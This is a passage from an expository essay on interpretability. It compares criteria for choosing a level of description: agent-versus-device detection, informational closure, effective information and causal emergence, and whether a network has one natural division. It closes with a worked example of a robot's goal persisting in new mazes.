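| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, slightly |

The odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent when the triangle goes straight to a balloon. A triangle that takes the slow route still counts as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there.

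In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device model scored 64.5 and an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1. Lower scores are better, so the device model was favoured by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to change its goal now and then. This agent scored 30.3, so the agent model was now favoured. The path was the same in both comparisons, so the result depended on which agents were included. The wall-following triangle might also look more like an agent if "avoid walls" were among the possible goals.

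A longer list of devices can cause the opposite problem. If any program counts as a device, one of them simulates an agent with the right goal and copies its behaviour. This adds only the fixed length of the simulator, so an agent model's advantage can never exceed that amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Their method compares only behaviour, so it doesn't show what is inside the system.

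### Self-sufficiency

When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b. It doesn't depend on the state of each electron in the transistors. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, look for levels like this in systems that nobody designed. Let X be the detailed process and Z a coarser description of it. Z is informationally closed if

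I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits we save in describing one thing by knowing another. The equation means that the details below Z don't help us predict Z any better than Z's own past does.

One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, we pick a molecule at random and move it to the other chamber with some fixed probability. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left and the probability is one half, the number on the left falls with probability 0.5 × 30/40 = 37.5%, rises with probability 12.5% and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities don't depend on which 30 molecules are on the left. There are over a trillion ways to arrange the molecules but only 41 possible counts, and we can simulate the count exactly without tracking individual molecules. The count satisfies closure even though it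 isn't fully predictable.

A system can have several closed levels. For example, if someone wanders at random around a network of villages, with many paths inside each village and few between them, we can predict their next village from their current one without knowing which house they are in. If some villages have 10 houses and others have 20, we can also predict the size of the next village from the size of the current one. So this criterion gives us a list of nested levels but doesn't choose among them.

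If the only criterion is that the details don't improve a level's prediction of its own future, useless levels also qualify. A description that assigns the number 1 to everything predicts its own future perfectly. Pure noise qualifies too, because even the details can't predict it. Rosas and colleagues address this by finding the smallest machine that could generate the behaviour at each level. A constant and pure noise both need only a one-state machine, so neither counts as doing real computation. Two exact copies of the same process have the same machine, so they count once.

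A quantity can stay constant without storing anything about the past. Two simple programs that update a ring of zeros and ones show this. The first replaces each cell with 1 if the sum of the cell and its two neighbours is odd, and with 0 if it is even. This never changes whether the ring's total is odd or even, so the ring stores one bit about how it started. The second program adds only one neighbour, always on the same side. After the first step the ring's total is always even, so we can't use it to learn how the ring started.

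A description of an agent in terms of its plans is closed if knowing the neurons' activations wouldn't help us predict how the plans will change. Few descriptions of a trained network are likely to be exactly closed, but we could measure how many bits the lower-level details add to our predictions and prefer levels where that number is small.

### Causal strength

Passing the closure test shows that a level is a valid summary. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that it doesn't show whether the level adds anything to our account of what causes what. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a measure called effective information. We put the system into each of its states equally often, let it take one step, and calculate how much the starting state tells us about the result:

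EI = H(E) − H(E | C).

C is the starting state we choose, E is the effect, and H is uncertainty in bits. H(E) is our uncertainty about the effect before we know C, and H(E | C) is our average uncertainty about it once we know C.

One example is a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to each of those three states with probability 1/3. From state 4, it always stays in state 4.

1. If we start in each state equally often, each state is also equally likely after one step. Four equally likely results make H(E) = 2 bits.
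2. From states 1, 2 and 3, there are three equally likely results, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. From state 4 there is none. The average is ¾ × 1.585 ≈ 1.19 bits.
3. So EI = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

If we merge states 1 to 3 into one state, A, then A always leads to A, and 4 always leads to 4. If we start in each state equally often, H(E) is 1 bit and H(E | C) is 0, so EI is 1 bit. The coarser description has more effective information than the finer one, which Hoel calls causal emergence.

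| States in the description | Effective information | Maximum for that many states | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.41 |
| {1, 2}, 3, 4 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| {1, 2, 3}, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |

The last row shows that merging states doesn't help by itself. It has to group states that do similar things.

Merging can also help when nothing is random, as in most neural networks once we fix the input. Hoel gives the example of six AND gates connected in a loop. Each state determines the next, but many states lead to the same one, so the effective information is 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. Grouping the gates appropriately raises it to 3 bits.

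In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Aaronson objects that the gain comes from the way Hoel spreads the interventions. States 1 to 3 together receive three-quarters of the interventions in the detailed description, but A, which merges them, receives only half in the merged description. If we instead start in A three-quarters of the time, the merged description also has 0.81 bits, and the gain disappears. Aaronson adds that someone who knows the exact state can work out the merged state, so knowing the exact state can't make prediction harder.

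Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replies that using the same spread of interventions for both descriptions would have strange results. To measure how a light switch affects a bulb, we'd have to weight "on" and "off" by the number of atomic arrangements that make up each one. That is a good reason to weight them equally if we are about to flip the switch ourselves, but it doesn't show that the merged description contains more causation than the detailed one, because the figures for the two descriptions cover different sets of interventions.

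Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, found cases of causal emergence under more than a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics. This answers critics who suspected that causal emergence was a quirk of one measure. Comolatti and Hoel also proved that all of these measures combine a few basic terms, chiefly how reliably a cause produces its effect and how far the effect depends on that cause. These shared terms make the agreement between the measures less surprising.

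In the 2025 version, Hoel accepts that the theory shouldn't depend on a uniform spread. This version drops the part of the measure that rewards a description for having more states, and uses the share of the maximum instead. It also merges states one step at a time and credits each level with the improvement it brings, rather than looking for a single best level. In the four-state system, the finest level gets 0.41, merging states 1 and 2 adds 0.17, and including state 3 in the group adds the remaining 0.42.

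The new measure is still higher for the merged description when both descriptions use the same spread of interventions. With three-quarters of the interventions on A, both have 0.81 bits, but merging lowers the maximum from 2 bits to 1, so the merged description's share is 0.81 and the unmerged description's is 0.41. All of that gain comes from dividing by the maximum, so someone who thinks causal strength should be an amount rather than a share has no reason to accept it.

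*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the method from one path of mergers to every possible grouping. A system with eight states already has 4,140 groupings. In a system with five states, only five of the 52 groupings improve on everything below them, and the largest improvement comes from the one most people would pick by eye. Jansma and Hoel reject both the view that no level is privileged and the view that only the lowest level does anything. But they assume that we know every transition probability at the lowest level, which nobody can list for a network with billions of weights.

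Dewhurst (2020) gives a more modest reading in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, arguing that the coarse level has no causal powers of its own because we can't intervene on a coarse state without also intervening on the detailed states that make it up. On this reading, the coarse level offers a better explanation, and effective information is a way to find patterns that are real in Dennett's sense. An analyst can use the measure this way without taking a side on whether higher levels have causal powers.

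*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out a fault that matters more for choosing a level: maximising effective information does not account for how much the merger damages the level's ability to predict itself. Later versions therefore also require the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

### One true division or many

These criteria may all be ways of finding a division that already exists in the network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints", a phrase from Plato, who compared good classification to good butchery. They reject neurons and attention heads as the natural parts because both are often polysemantic, and they look to better methods for finding the right ones. Williams and colleagues reply that the metaphor assumes a network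 has one natural division regardless of what we want to explain, and that nobody has shown this.

There is a good case for dividing a network along its natural boundaries. Sharkey and colleagues start from the hypothesis that networks generalise by reusing the same computations on many inputs. If that's right, a division that follows the reused parts should help us predict new behaviour, edit the network and watch for danger. A division made for one of those jobs may be no use for the others. We also can't design a division around a danger we haven't thought of. If every research group chose parts to suit its own question, the groups would find it hard to check one another's results.

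It is also reasonable to hope for a single account. The matrix and coset accounts of the permutation networks seemed to conflict until a third account explained why each had fitted.

Williams and colleagues base their case on the life sciences. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and each level has its own mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a single event to someone studying a circuit and a complicated process to someone studying the channels in its membrane, and both are right. On this view, feature splitting may not be a defect. One feature for base64 text could be the best unit for stopping a model from writing base64, while three finer features could be better for explaining how the model chooses the next character. Detecting deception might need yet another division.

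Williams and colleagues want us to judge divisions of a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Most divisions would do badly on all three, so we can't divide a network however we like.

The two sides agree about more than the metaphor of carving at the joints suggests. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network for interpretability, and they define understanding by what we can do with it, such as predicting behaviour on any input. They could also accept nested levels, since a body has joints in its fingers as well as its shoulders. But a single set of joints can't accommodate two good divisions that cut across each other. The pair-matching network has two such divisions, one that groups unit 1 with unit 2 and another that groups unit 1 with unit 3.

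That network is tiny and hand-built, so it proves only that cross-cutting divisions are possible. The question is still open for large trained networks. Researchers could make progress by testing a division chosen for one purpose on other purposes. If the same division kept performing best, that would be good evidence that the network has natural joints. Until someone shows that, it is safer to choose a division for a stated purpose and not assume it will work for others.

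### Will it keep pursuing this goal in a new setting?

Suppose a robot has learned to find a blue balloon in a set of mazes, and we want to know whether it will keep heading for the balloon in new ones. At any moment, the balloon is straight ahead, off to one side or hidden behind a wall. In the old mazes, all three are equally likely at the next step, regardless of which is true now. While the balloon is hidden, the robot has a one in ten chance at each step of switching to a different balloon for good.

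This is the four-state system again with one change, since state 3 ("hidden") now sometimes leads to state 4 ("switched"). We have to choose between two coarser descriptions:

- **Two states:** the robot is still after the blue balloon, or it has switched.
- **Three states:** the blue balloon is in view, it is hidden, or the robot has switched.

| Criterion | Two states | Three states | Favours |
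|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity of the model | One state fewer | One state more | Two states |
| Predicting the next step in the old mazes | Slightly worse | Better by about 0.05 bits per step | Three states |
| Self-sufficiency | No, since it matters whether the balloon is hidden | Yes | Three states |
| Effective information | 0.89 bits | 0.79 bits | Two states |
| Share of the maximum (Hoel's revision) | 0.89 | 0.50 | Two states |

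A third state makes the model more complex but improves its predictions. If the state takes 50 bits to describe, the better predictions save that many bits after about 900 steps. With a shorter record, an analyst minimising the total description length would choose two states.

In the old mazes, the two-state description looks fine. The balloon is hidden a third of the time, so the robot switches on about one step in 30, and the probability that it is still pursuing the blue balloon after 20 steps is (29/30)²⁰, or about 51%. The three-state description gives the same probability.

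In a maze with so many walls that the balloon is always hidden, the chance that the robot is still on course after 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In an open field, where the balloon is always in view, the chance is 100%. The two-state description gives 51% in both cases. Its switching rate of one in 30 combines the robot's one-in-ten chance of switching when it can't see the balloon with the fact that the balloon was hidden a third of the time in the old mazes, and only the robot's one-in-ten chance carries over to a new maze.

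For this question we should therefore choose three states, and self-sufficiency is the best criterion for making that choice. Effective information is higher for the two-state description because that description is nearly deterministic, but we want to know about the rare exceptions. Two states are enough for someone who only needs to know how often the robot will reach the blue balloon in the old mazes.

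The comparison between agents and devices also depends on which agents we include. If we include only agents that never change their goals, then when the robot switches goals partway along a path, we could conclude that it has no goal at all, as happened with the triangle. Once we include agents that switch, the comparison may favor the agent model, but that model treats switches as chance events, so it gives us no reason to check whether the balloon was hidden.

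Self-sufficiency has a limit too, because we can test it only on differences that occurred. If every balloon in the old mazes was round, the three-state description could pass every test and we still wouldn't know whether the robot is after blue things or round things, as with the agent trained on red crosses.
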